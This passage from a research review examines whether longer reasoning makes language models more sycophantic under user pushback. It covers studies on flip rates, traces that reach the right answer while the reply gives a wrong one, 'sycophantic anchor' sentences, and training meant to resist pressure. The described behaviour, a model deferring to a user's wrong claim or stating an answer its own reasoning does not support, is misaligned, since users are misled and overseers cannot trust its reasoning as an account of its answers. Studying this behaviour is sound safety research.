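| 1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 6.9% | 29.2% |
| 8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 14.0% | 47.7% |
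| 235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 18.9% | 55.5% |

The gains on hard questions partly reflect how the researchers chose those questions. For the logic and algorithm problems, they kept only the problem types on which Qwen3-1.7B with thinking beat Qwen3-235B without it by more than ten points. The selection of easy questions did not favour thinking in this way.

Overall accuracy could still hide some right answers that became wrong with thinking on, but the error rates in the table limit how many. Qwen3-1.7B got 89.0% of the easy questions right with thinking off and 6.2% wrong with thinking on. Even if it had answered all of that 6.2% correctly with thinking off, it would have lost only 7% of its right answers. For the 8B model, the maximum is 2%.

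These limits are low for models of this size, and they count against the idea that reasoning by itself makes small models abandon what they know. The monitoring hypothesis could still be true under pushback, if a model treats an objection as a reason to doubt an answer it would otherwise confirm. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, conflict between a model's first intuitive answer and its later reasoning often triggers overthinking. An objection could create such a conflict.

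*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that reply length had little effect on accuracy for easy questions and for those that the model could hardly ever solve. On questions that the model solved only some of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of a correct reply, and fell when replies were much shorter or longer. Pushback may also work best on these questions, given Guo and colleagues' finding about inconsistent answers.

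### Whether longer reasoning causes the mistakes

Even among a model's replies to the same question, long ones are less often correct than short ones. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), choosing the shortest reply instead of a random one raised accuracy on maths tests by 2.2 to 15.7 points in almost every comparison, while choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points. But the experimenters did not set the length of the replies, so the result has the same weakness as Gema and colleagues' second setup.

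In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The model's wrong answers contained twice as many words such as "wait" and "however" as its right ones. When Ding and colleagues suppressed these words on a set of 500 maths problems, the replies became about 1,000 tokens shorter, but accuracy barely changed. This suggests that the second thoughts these words introduce did not cause most of the mistakes.

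The suppression changed how the model failed. Failures that Ding and colleagues attributed to excessive reflection or running out of tokens fell from 86% to 37%, but accuracy stayed about the same, so other mistakes must have taken their place. Much of the association between hesitation and error in this model probably arises because it hesitates over problems it cannot solve.

### Limited attention as a source of error

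Wu and colleagues' formula gives every step in a chain the same chance of error. The interference hypothesis requires something stronger, which is that later steps are more error-prone because the model has more text to keep track of. *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes this for tasks in which a model must follow an exact state, such as the order of items after a series of swaps. Its formula for the chance of an error at step *d* is

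*e*(*d*) = *e*₀ + *kd*

where *e*₀ is a constant and *k* is about 0.001, so each step is 0.1 points riskier than the one before.

On these puzzles, GPT-4o's accuracy was 78% when the shortest solution took 10 moves and 34% when it took 30. If the error rate per move were constant, accuracy at 30 moves would be 47%. The rising rate gives about 35%, close to the actual result. Accuracy fell to 50% at between 19 and 31 moves, depending on the model. As the interference hypothesis predicts, this limit grew in open models with the square root of the model's width (the size of its internal representations), so smaller models should reach it sooner.

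Using this as evidence for the hypothesis has two problems. First, the experiment varied the number of moves in the puzzle as a proxy for position in the trace. But a 30-move puzzle is also harder to plan, which could explain the extra mistakes. Second, according to the theory, the error rate rises because attention spreads over more text. The measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the rise, and the researchers did not separately measure the factor they blame for the rest.

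Even if the theory is right, it predicts no harm from longer reasoning on short arithmetic problems or in open-ended conversation. A disputed fact or a quick calculation would usually fall well below the limit.

### Distraction and social pressure

A distracting sentence and a user's objection both add text that could lead a model to the wrong answer, but the model should respond to them differently. It should ignore an irrelevant probability in a question about counting games, but consider an objection, because users are sometimes right. Training may also have taught the model to please the person who objects, which wouldn't affect how it handles an irrelevant snippet of Python code.

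A model could therefore resist distractors but not social pressure, or the reverse. o3 ignored the number distractors at every assigned length, but that does not show how it would respond to a user who insisted that there were 26 games. Claude Opus 4's mistake on the same task is not sycophancy, because nobody had proposed 26.

The interference hypothesis covers both cases, since it concerns competition between pieces of text. An experimenter could test whether the social element adds anything by presenting the same wrong answer either as something the user claims is correct or within unrelated material of the same length. If longer reasoning raises errors equally in both conditions, interference is enough to explain the harm. A larger rise when the user makes the claim would suggest rationalisation or a tendency to defer.

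### An experiment on length, pushback and model size

None of these studies varies reasoning length and pushback together across several sizes of one model family. Lee comes closest by changing the length limit on replies to pushback, but this limit can cut off a model's reasoning before it finishes, which is different from asking it to reason briefly. The Qwen3-4B and OLMo-2 7B results come from different families, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size.

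Three other experiments each address only part of the question. Yang and colleagues compared no reasoning with maximum reasoning under pushback, but only in two large commercial models. Kim and Flanigan tested three amounts of reasoning in GPT-4o, but on moral questions without clear answers. Aamir and Bin Adil challenged eight models on the same 568 questions to study the effect of model size, not reasoning length.

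The missing experiment could use Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each model would first answer questions without reasoning, and the experimenter would keep only those it answers correctly almost every time. Every version of the conversation would then include the same first answer, so reasoning could affect only the response to the next message.

That message would be a neutral request to answer again, a bare "Are you sure?", a claim that a particular wrong answer is right, or unrelated text containing that wrong answer. For each message, the experimenter would randomly assign a thinking budget, for example 0, 250, 1,000 or 4,000 tokens. The analysis should compare results by assigned budget rather than by the length of the reasoning produced, because a model may write more when it is already likely to answer incorrectly.

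The questions should include well-known facts, short calculations and long deductions, because the hypotheses predict different effects on each. For the claim about small models to hold, the flip rate would have to rise with the reasoning budget, and rise more at 1.7 billion parameters than at 32 billion, after subtracting the changes that follow a neutral request.

The experiment would need about 680 initially correct answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the flip rate from 10% to 15%, if the conditions used separate questions. For a model that reliably answers 40% of questions correctly, that means starting with about 1,700 questions per condition. Detecting a five-point difference between the effects in two models would need roughly twice as many per condition. Using the same questions in every condition would probably reduce these numbers.

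## Evidence from reasoning traces and attempts to intervene

A flip rate measures how often a model gives up a correct answer, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning went wrong or reached the right answer before the reply gave a different one. The monitoring and rationalisation hypotheses both assume that the reasoning itself goes wrong. Researchers have read traces to find where the error arises, and have changed them to test whether they affect the answer at all.

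### Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, extended their earlier work on repeated challenges. A model answers a question in the first of nine rounds. In each of the other eight, the user repeats the question and adds an objection. The objections are of the same kinds as in the earlier work and come in random order. Two of them name a wrong answer.

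In every round, the researchers recorded whether the reply was right and whether the trace had reached the right answer, which gives four possible outcomes. They had Qwen3-32B identify the option each trace reached, without showing it the question or the correct answer.

| | Reply right | Reply wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace right** | The model keeps its answer | Only the reply gives way |
| **Trace wrong** | Only the reply is right | Both give way |

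Li and colleagues use the term "unfaithful capitulation" for cases where a model keeps the correct answer in its reasoning trace but gives a different one in its reply. In one example, Qwen3-32B correctly answered C to a question about where tonsil tissue is found. When asked "Are you sure?", it worked through the options in its trace and settled on C again, but then replied with D.

The table shows how often this happened on two sets of 700 multiple-choice questions. The flip rate counts right answers that the model gave up after any of the eight objections. The last two columns split that rate by whether the trace was still right when the answer first flipped.

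| Questions and mode | Flip rate | Trace right at first flip | Lost, trace right | Lost, trace not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, thinking | 12.0% | 50.7% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| General knowledge, no thinking | 30.1% | 12.8% | 3.9% | 26.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, thinking | 17.5% | 50.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, no thinking | 37.1% | 14.6% | 5.4% | 31.7% |

Thinking cut the flip rate by more than half on both sets, with *D* at about −18 points on one and −20 on the other. This strongly supports the verification hypothesis in a large model.

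Li and colleagues instead emphasise that the share of flips with a right trace rose from about 14% without thinking to about 50% with it, and they conclude that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer. The last two columns suggest a smaller effect, since mismatches rose by only two or three points as a share of all right answers. Their share of flips rose more because thinking mainly removed the failures in which the trace was also wrong, which left fewer flips in total. With thinking off there is also no separate trace, so the judge presumably assessed the reasoning in the visible reply, where a model is less likely to contradict itself from one line to the next.

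Some of the mismatched traces were less decisive than the labels suggest. When GPT-4o read 100 of them, it named the same option as the first judge in 86 cases but found no clear conclusion in 13.

The researchers also examined which answer the model was most likely to give immediately after its trace. In 67 of 80 mismatches, it was the correct option, and they infer that something later overrides it. But when the trace was wrong and the reply right, the correct option was the most likely in only 1.5% of 197 cases. The test therefore seems to measure the trace's conclusion, whether or not that is correct. Random sampling may also explain some of the mismatches. Even when the trace and the reply were both right, the correct option had an average probability of 0.96, so a wrong answer could still be sampled by chance over eight rounds.

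Mismatches, where the reply departs from the trace's conclusion, are hard to explain by rationalisation, because the trace supports the right answer, or by monitoring, because the model's second look confirmed that answer. They also contradict the verification hypothesis's assumption that the model acts on the result of its check. Interference explains them better, since the user's words can still influence the reply as the model writes it, despite the trace. Li and colleagues report that mismatches were concentrated after objections that named a wrong option.

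### Mismatches in smaller models

Li and colleagues compared five sizes of Qwen3 in a separate experiment that used a fixed order of objections and a different judge. The table shows the share of first flips in which the reasoning trace was still correct. The last two columns give estimates of the number of flips behind each share, derived from the width of its confidence interval.

| Qwen3 model | Trace right, thinking | Trace right, no thinking | Flips, thinking | Flips, no thinking |
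|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 51% | 37% | about 60 | about 90 |
| 4B | 69% | 36% | about 45 | about 100 |
| 8B | 66% | 40% | about 40 | about 60 |
| 14B | 82% | 15% | about 60 | about 100 |
| 32B | 69% | 23% | about 45 | about 120 |

The share with a right trace is measured among the answers that the model gave up, whereas a flip rate is measured among those it first got right. Suppose a model has 100 right answers and gives up 30 of them without thinking, ten with a right trace, for a share of 33%. With thinking, the share would rise to 60% if the model gave up only ten answers, six of them with a right trace, but also if it gave up 50 answers, 30 of them with a right trace. The higher shares in thinking mode therefore cannot show that thinking harms small models, and the paper gives no flip rates by size.

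By the estimated counts, thinking mode produced fewer flips at every model size, including 1.7 billion parameters. If both modes answered the same questions and thinking did not greatly reduce the number of right first answers, the flip rate was also lower with thinking, even in the smallest model. This evidence is only indirect, since the counts may exclude flips whose trace reached no clear conclusion. Still, it goes against the claim that deliberation makes small models less robust to social pressure, and it comes from the same model family that Christophe and colleagues used to support that claim.

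With thinking on, the trace was wrong or unclear in about half of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's flips. In those cases, the model seems to have lost the answer while reasoning.

### Sentences that commit a small model to agreement

Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the point at which small models start to agree with a user. They tested four reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on school science questions. In each conversation, the user first talks about a personal worry or experience, then asks the question and suggests a wrong answer. Because the suggestion comes before the model has answered, the experiment measures sycophancy and not capitulation. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in more than half of ten attempts without the suggestion.

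For each sentence in a trace, the model finished its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. If 16 of the first 20 attempts reach the right answer but only five of the second 20 do, the sentence has lowered accuracy by 55 percentage points. Any sentence that lowers accuracy by at least 50 points is a "sycophantic anchor".

In one example, the user mentions that an earthquake and tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggests that tidal waves and sedimentation are the most common events at the edges of tectonic plates. The first four sentences of the trace favour the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. The fifth refers to the destroyed village and leans towards the user's answer. The odds move from about 220 to 1 for the correct answer to about 11 to 1 against it.

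This method gives better evidence than reading traces because it tests what happens when the model takes a different path. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 87% of the traces that ended in agreement contained an anchor. Most anchors came 5% to 15% of the way through the trace. Claude Opus 4.5 sorted them into six types. The most common was false rationalisation, a plausible but incorrect argument, at 41%. In another 22%, the model deferred to the user.

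These results favour the rationalisation hypothesis, but the figures should be read with caution. Claude was told that every sentence was an anchor and had to choose one of the six types, so it could not call a sentence harmless. One of the published examples of false rationalisation says only that bacteria live everywhere. The reported total of 1,462 anchors in 101 traces, or more than 14 per trace, is also hard to believe. Accuracy would have to drop by 50 points, recover and drop again more than a dozen times, which is hardly possible in traces that average about 20 sentences. R1-Distill-Llama-8B graded its own answers, and errors in that grading may have created false anchors.

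Duszenko and colleagues also tested whether the agreement was settled before the reasoning began. A simple classifier using the model's internal state at the end of the prompt distinguished future anchors from other sentences with 55% to 68% accuracy, where chance is 50%. At the anchor itself, accuracy was 73% to 78%. Much of the agreement therefore seems to develop during reasoning, but 68% is too far above chance to rule out an earlier influence. The 68% figure came from the smallest model, which also had the smallest rise in accuracy, 8.5 points compared with 17.8 in the 8B Llama model.

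None of the models answered with thinking off. A trace can contain the sentence that led a model to agree even if the model would have agreed more often without a trace.

haliseker's blog post *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?* gives some further support for rationalisation. In its experiment, a user disagreed with two small reasoning models about 52 moral dilemmas. The 7B Qwen model changed its answer 31.2% of the time and the 8B Llama model 11.9%. In 73% of the changes, the trace contained a new ethical argument for the user's side, while only 15% showed open deference to the user. As in the science questions, a classifier predicted changes better at the end of the reasoning than at the start. But moral dilemmas have no correct answer, so changing sides may be reasonable.

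The same post describes attempts to reduce yielding by altering the models' internal activity. Large effects in pilot tests mostly disappeared in larger tests. Aamir and Bin Adil similarly failed to find a usable capitulation direction in two smaller models. On one borderline dilemma, even a random change to the activity made the model yield more. This resembles distraction in people, but a single dilemma is very weak evidence for interference.

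Feng and colleagues found similar rationalisations in some traces, including calculation errors and one-sided arguments that led to the suggested answer. But reasoning reduced sycophancy overall in the small models in their experiment. Rationalisation can therefore explain individual failures even when reasoning helps on average.

### Reasoning and answers that give way together

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model shifted towards a user's wrong claim, its reasoning trace and final answer nearly always shifted together. The researchers gave five commercial models image-based tasks, such as reading a clock, interpreting a pathology slide or solving a geometry problem. For each task a model got right, they had a user claim a wrong answer. A panel of other models judged whether the reasoning and the final answer had moved towards that claim.

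When the user objected to a model's answer, the models switched to the user's answer in 11% to 54% of cases. Reasoning traces and final answers switched at nearly the same rate, with an average difference of less than one percentage point. In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, half of Qwen3-32B's flips followed a trace that still had the correct answer.

Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Li and colleagues' judge looked only at the trace's final conclusion, whereas the panel counted reasoning as sycophantic if it conceded to the user at any point. A trace that concedes and then recovers could therefore pass the judge's test but fail the panel's. The panel also saw the final answer, which may have influenced how it read the reasoning.

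When the user's claim came with the question, a flat assertion of the wrong answer changed 58% of answers, while a claim of authority changed 45%. This is the reverse of what the rationalisation hypothesis predicts. The length of the reasoning was not consistently related to yielding, which counts weakly against interference, although the researchers did not assign the length.

### Whether the trace decides the answer

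A trace is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. An unfaithful trace may rationalise an answer the model would have given without it.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied decisions to refuse or comply with a request in four models, including Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think. A classifier that read the model's internal state at the first token of the reasoning trace predicted the final decision with 76% to 88% accuracy, adjusted for the unequal numbers of refusals and compliances. The researchers also cut traces short and sampled several final replies from each. When they kept at least the first fifth of a trace, the replies nearly always gave the same decision.

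Between 15% and 34% of traces later switched from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or the reverse, but 71% to 92% of those switches had no significant effect on the final decision. About three-quarters of the switches came when at least 95% of the possible replies already led to the same decision.

These results suggest that reading a trace can make a model seem more undecided than it is. Under the interference hypothesis, the growing trace causes the harm, so decisions should become less stable as it gets longer. Here they became more stable, and the sycophantic anchors came early, when there was little text to compete with the question.

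However, refusing a request is different from defending a fact, because a model may detect a dangerous request immediately but need to work out a sum step by step. Ri and colleagues cite other studies in which the first tokens predict the final answer much better for easy questions than for hard ones.

Switching thinking on or off left the usual decision unchanged for at least 70% of prompts. In both small models, most of the changes with thinking on were towards compliance, for harmless and harmful requests. This is a rare case of thinking making small models more accommodating, although no user had disagreed with them.

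In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), models wrote almost the same reasoning for opposite answers. Eight large models answered factual questions after seeing a document that contained a wrong answer. In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's answer under one set of instructions and rejected it under another. The model's two explanations in each case had an average similarity of 0.78, where 1 means identical. Pairs of explanations for the same answer scored 0.82, and explanations of unrelated questions scored 0.14.

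For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described Tsutomu Seki as an astronomer, a discoverer of comets and a guitar teacher in both explanations. It then accepted the claim that Seki was a politician in one and rejected it in the other, so the facts it listed cannot account for the difference. However, this kind of similarity score mainly reflects the topic of a text and may barely change when a short phrase reverses the conclusion. GPT-4o's explanations did change reliably with its answers, so the finding does not hold for every model.

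### Following the last stated answer

An answer written in a trace can influence a small model more than the reasoning before it. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models worked solutions to arithmetic problems and asked for the final answer. Some solutions had correct steps and others had errors, and each ended by stating either the right answer or a wrong one. The table shows how often two small models gave the right answer.

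| Supplied solution | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps, right final line | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong steps, right final line | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct steps, wrong final line | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong steps, wrong final line | 2% | 4.7% |

Errors in the steps hardly mattered when the final line was right, but when it was wrong, correct steps still led to a correct answer in little more than a third of cases. In related tests, Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong final line every time, while the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 did so in 30% of cases and Qwen2.5-32B in 1%.

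The decline with size looks steep, but some of it may come from the wording, because Garcia used a more forceful version of the wrong line for the 3B and 7B models in those tests. The models also read a finished solution instead of writing their own, and no user applied pressure.

If the pattern carries over to pushback, it would help explain why a small model might abandon a correct answer while reasoning. A trace that repeats the user's suggestion in its last lines could lead the model to adopt it, even after correct working. The model would not need a persuasive argument to switch, so the result favours interference between rival answers over rationalisation. On this account, small models should also seldom contradict the conclusions of their own traces. Li and colleagues' smallest Qwen3 model had the lowest share of such mismatches in thinking mode, but the difference from the 4B and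 8B models could be due to chance.

### Restoring and rewriting the reasoning

If models yield because their reasoning goes wrong, restoring correct reasoning should bring back the right answer. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues tested this on three of the models they studied, using questions on which a model had given way to all five kinds of pressure. They replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written before the user disagreed, left the user's claim in place, and had the model write only the final answer.

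On mathematical problems with figures, 79.2% of the answers became correct again. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.2 recovered nearly all of theirs, and GPT-5.4 Mini recovered about half. On pathology slides, only 31.4% of the answers became correct again.

The mathematical result shows that the text of the reasoning can determine the answer under pressure. Both the rationalisation and verification hypotheses depend on this, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them because it removed a bad argument and supplied a good one at the same time. The restored reasoning may also have stated the answer, in which case the model could have copied it. Repeating the experiment without the final answer in the restored reasoning would rule that out.

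On the pathology questions, the models usually kept the user's answer even with their own correct reasoning in context. This mismatch between reasoning and answer resembles those Li and colleagues reported, except that here the experimenters created it. Deference to the user may be enough to change an answer when there is no derivation to follow.

A complementary test would remove the user's objection, let the model solve the problem again, and then reintroduce the objection. Restoring an earlier trace is similar, but the objection stays in the context throughout.

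Li and colleagues tried a repair that assumed the trace was right. Whenever the trace and the reply disagreed, they had Qwen3-32B rewrite the reply to match the trace. On the general-knowledge questions, 13% of these rewrites corrected a wrong answer and 56% made a right answer wrong. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 19% and 35%. Final accuracy fell by 2.6 and 1.7 points on the two sets, respectively, and the flip rate rose by 11.2 and 9.3 points.

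Their explanation is that a trace written under pressure mentions both the user's option and the right one, and the new reply may give either. This explanation is incomplete, because a rewrite can only spoil an answer that was right. Unless the repaired conversations had already diverged from the originals, the original reply was often right when the trace seemed to contradict it. Qwen3-32B's traces were therefore not consistently more reliable than its replies. This weakens the idea that the model finds the right answer by thinking and social pressure merely stops it from stating that answer.

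### Seeing an earlier answer

The students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment yielded to the group much less after they had written down their own judgement. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) describes a similar experiment with language models. A model answered a question, received advice, and then answered again, with its first answer either visible or hidden. Showing the model its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21. When the first answer was hidden and the advice opposed it, models changed their answers in up to 85% of cases.

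Models also gave too much weight to opposing advice compared with supporting advice, even when they could see their first answer. Seeing that answer therefore makes a model hold to it more firmly but does not remove its sensitivity to criticism.

*Talked Out of the Truth* suggests that the protection varies between models. It compares the effect of a wrong claim included with the question to that of one made after the model had answered, when its first answer and reasoning were visible. The table shows how often each model gave the user's answer.

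| Model | Claim with the question | Claim after an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 36.9% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0% | 23.6% |

Only Grok became much firmer, while Claude and Gemini yielded more. The later claim also came with a request to reconsider, which may have cancelled the benefit of having committed to an answer. The monitoring hypothesis would predict this, since the request reopens the question.

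### Training against pressure

Training is another way to test the hypotheses. If training makes a model yield less without increasing its size, size cannot have been the only reason it yielded. It is difficult, however, to make a model resist pressure without also making it ignore evidence.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports an intervention that reduced deference to users but also made models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. It also reports that when a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, models more often sided with the source. Some sycophancy may therefore come from a general tendency to update on whatever a conversation contains. Such a tendency is closer to informational than to normative influence, and it could operate without rationalisation.

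In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) tried to separate resisting pressure from following evidence by rewarding each on its own. They wrote pairs of passages that supported opposite answers and combined each passage with stronger or weaker claims of authority. One reward encouraged a model to answer as it would without the pressure, while others encouraged it to follow the evidence in the passage, even when the authority disagreed.

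The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with one reward left out at a time and found that resisting pressure and following evidence were largely separate abilities. Removing the reward for resisting pressure raised a measure of how far replies shifted under pressure from 0.03 to 0.15 but barely changed agreement with the evidence. Removing the main reward for following evidence halved that agreement and raised the shift under pressure only to 0.05.

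But this model had scored 0.03 before any training. A preparatory stage raised its score to 0.14, and the separate rewards brought it back down, so on this measure the later training repaired damage from the earlier stage. Agreement with the evidence, however, doubled from its original level.

A test with different kinds of pressure gave clearer gains. On prompts that suggested a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by 16 or 17 percentage points after training in all five models tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 71.5% to 55.0%. The models gave in to "Are you sure?" in no more than 6.2% of cases even before training, so there was little room to improve.

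These gains are evidence against limited capacity as a complete explanation, because the models did not become larger. They suggest that training affects how much weight a small model gives to a user's opinion. Mohsin and colleagues did not vary reasoning, so the gains do not show whether such training would change *D*. KAIROS training does not show this either, because it taught models to reason and to answer among peers at the same time.

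Among the study's untrained models, the reasoning models Qwen3 and an 8B version of DeepSeek's R1 shifted less under pressure on factual questions than the ordinary Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. On matters of opinion, the reasoning models scored about twice as high on a measure of hedging and agreement with the user. The verification hypothesis predicts this split, but the comparison is limited evidence because the models also differ in their training.
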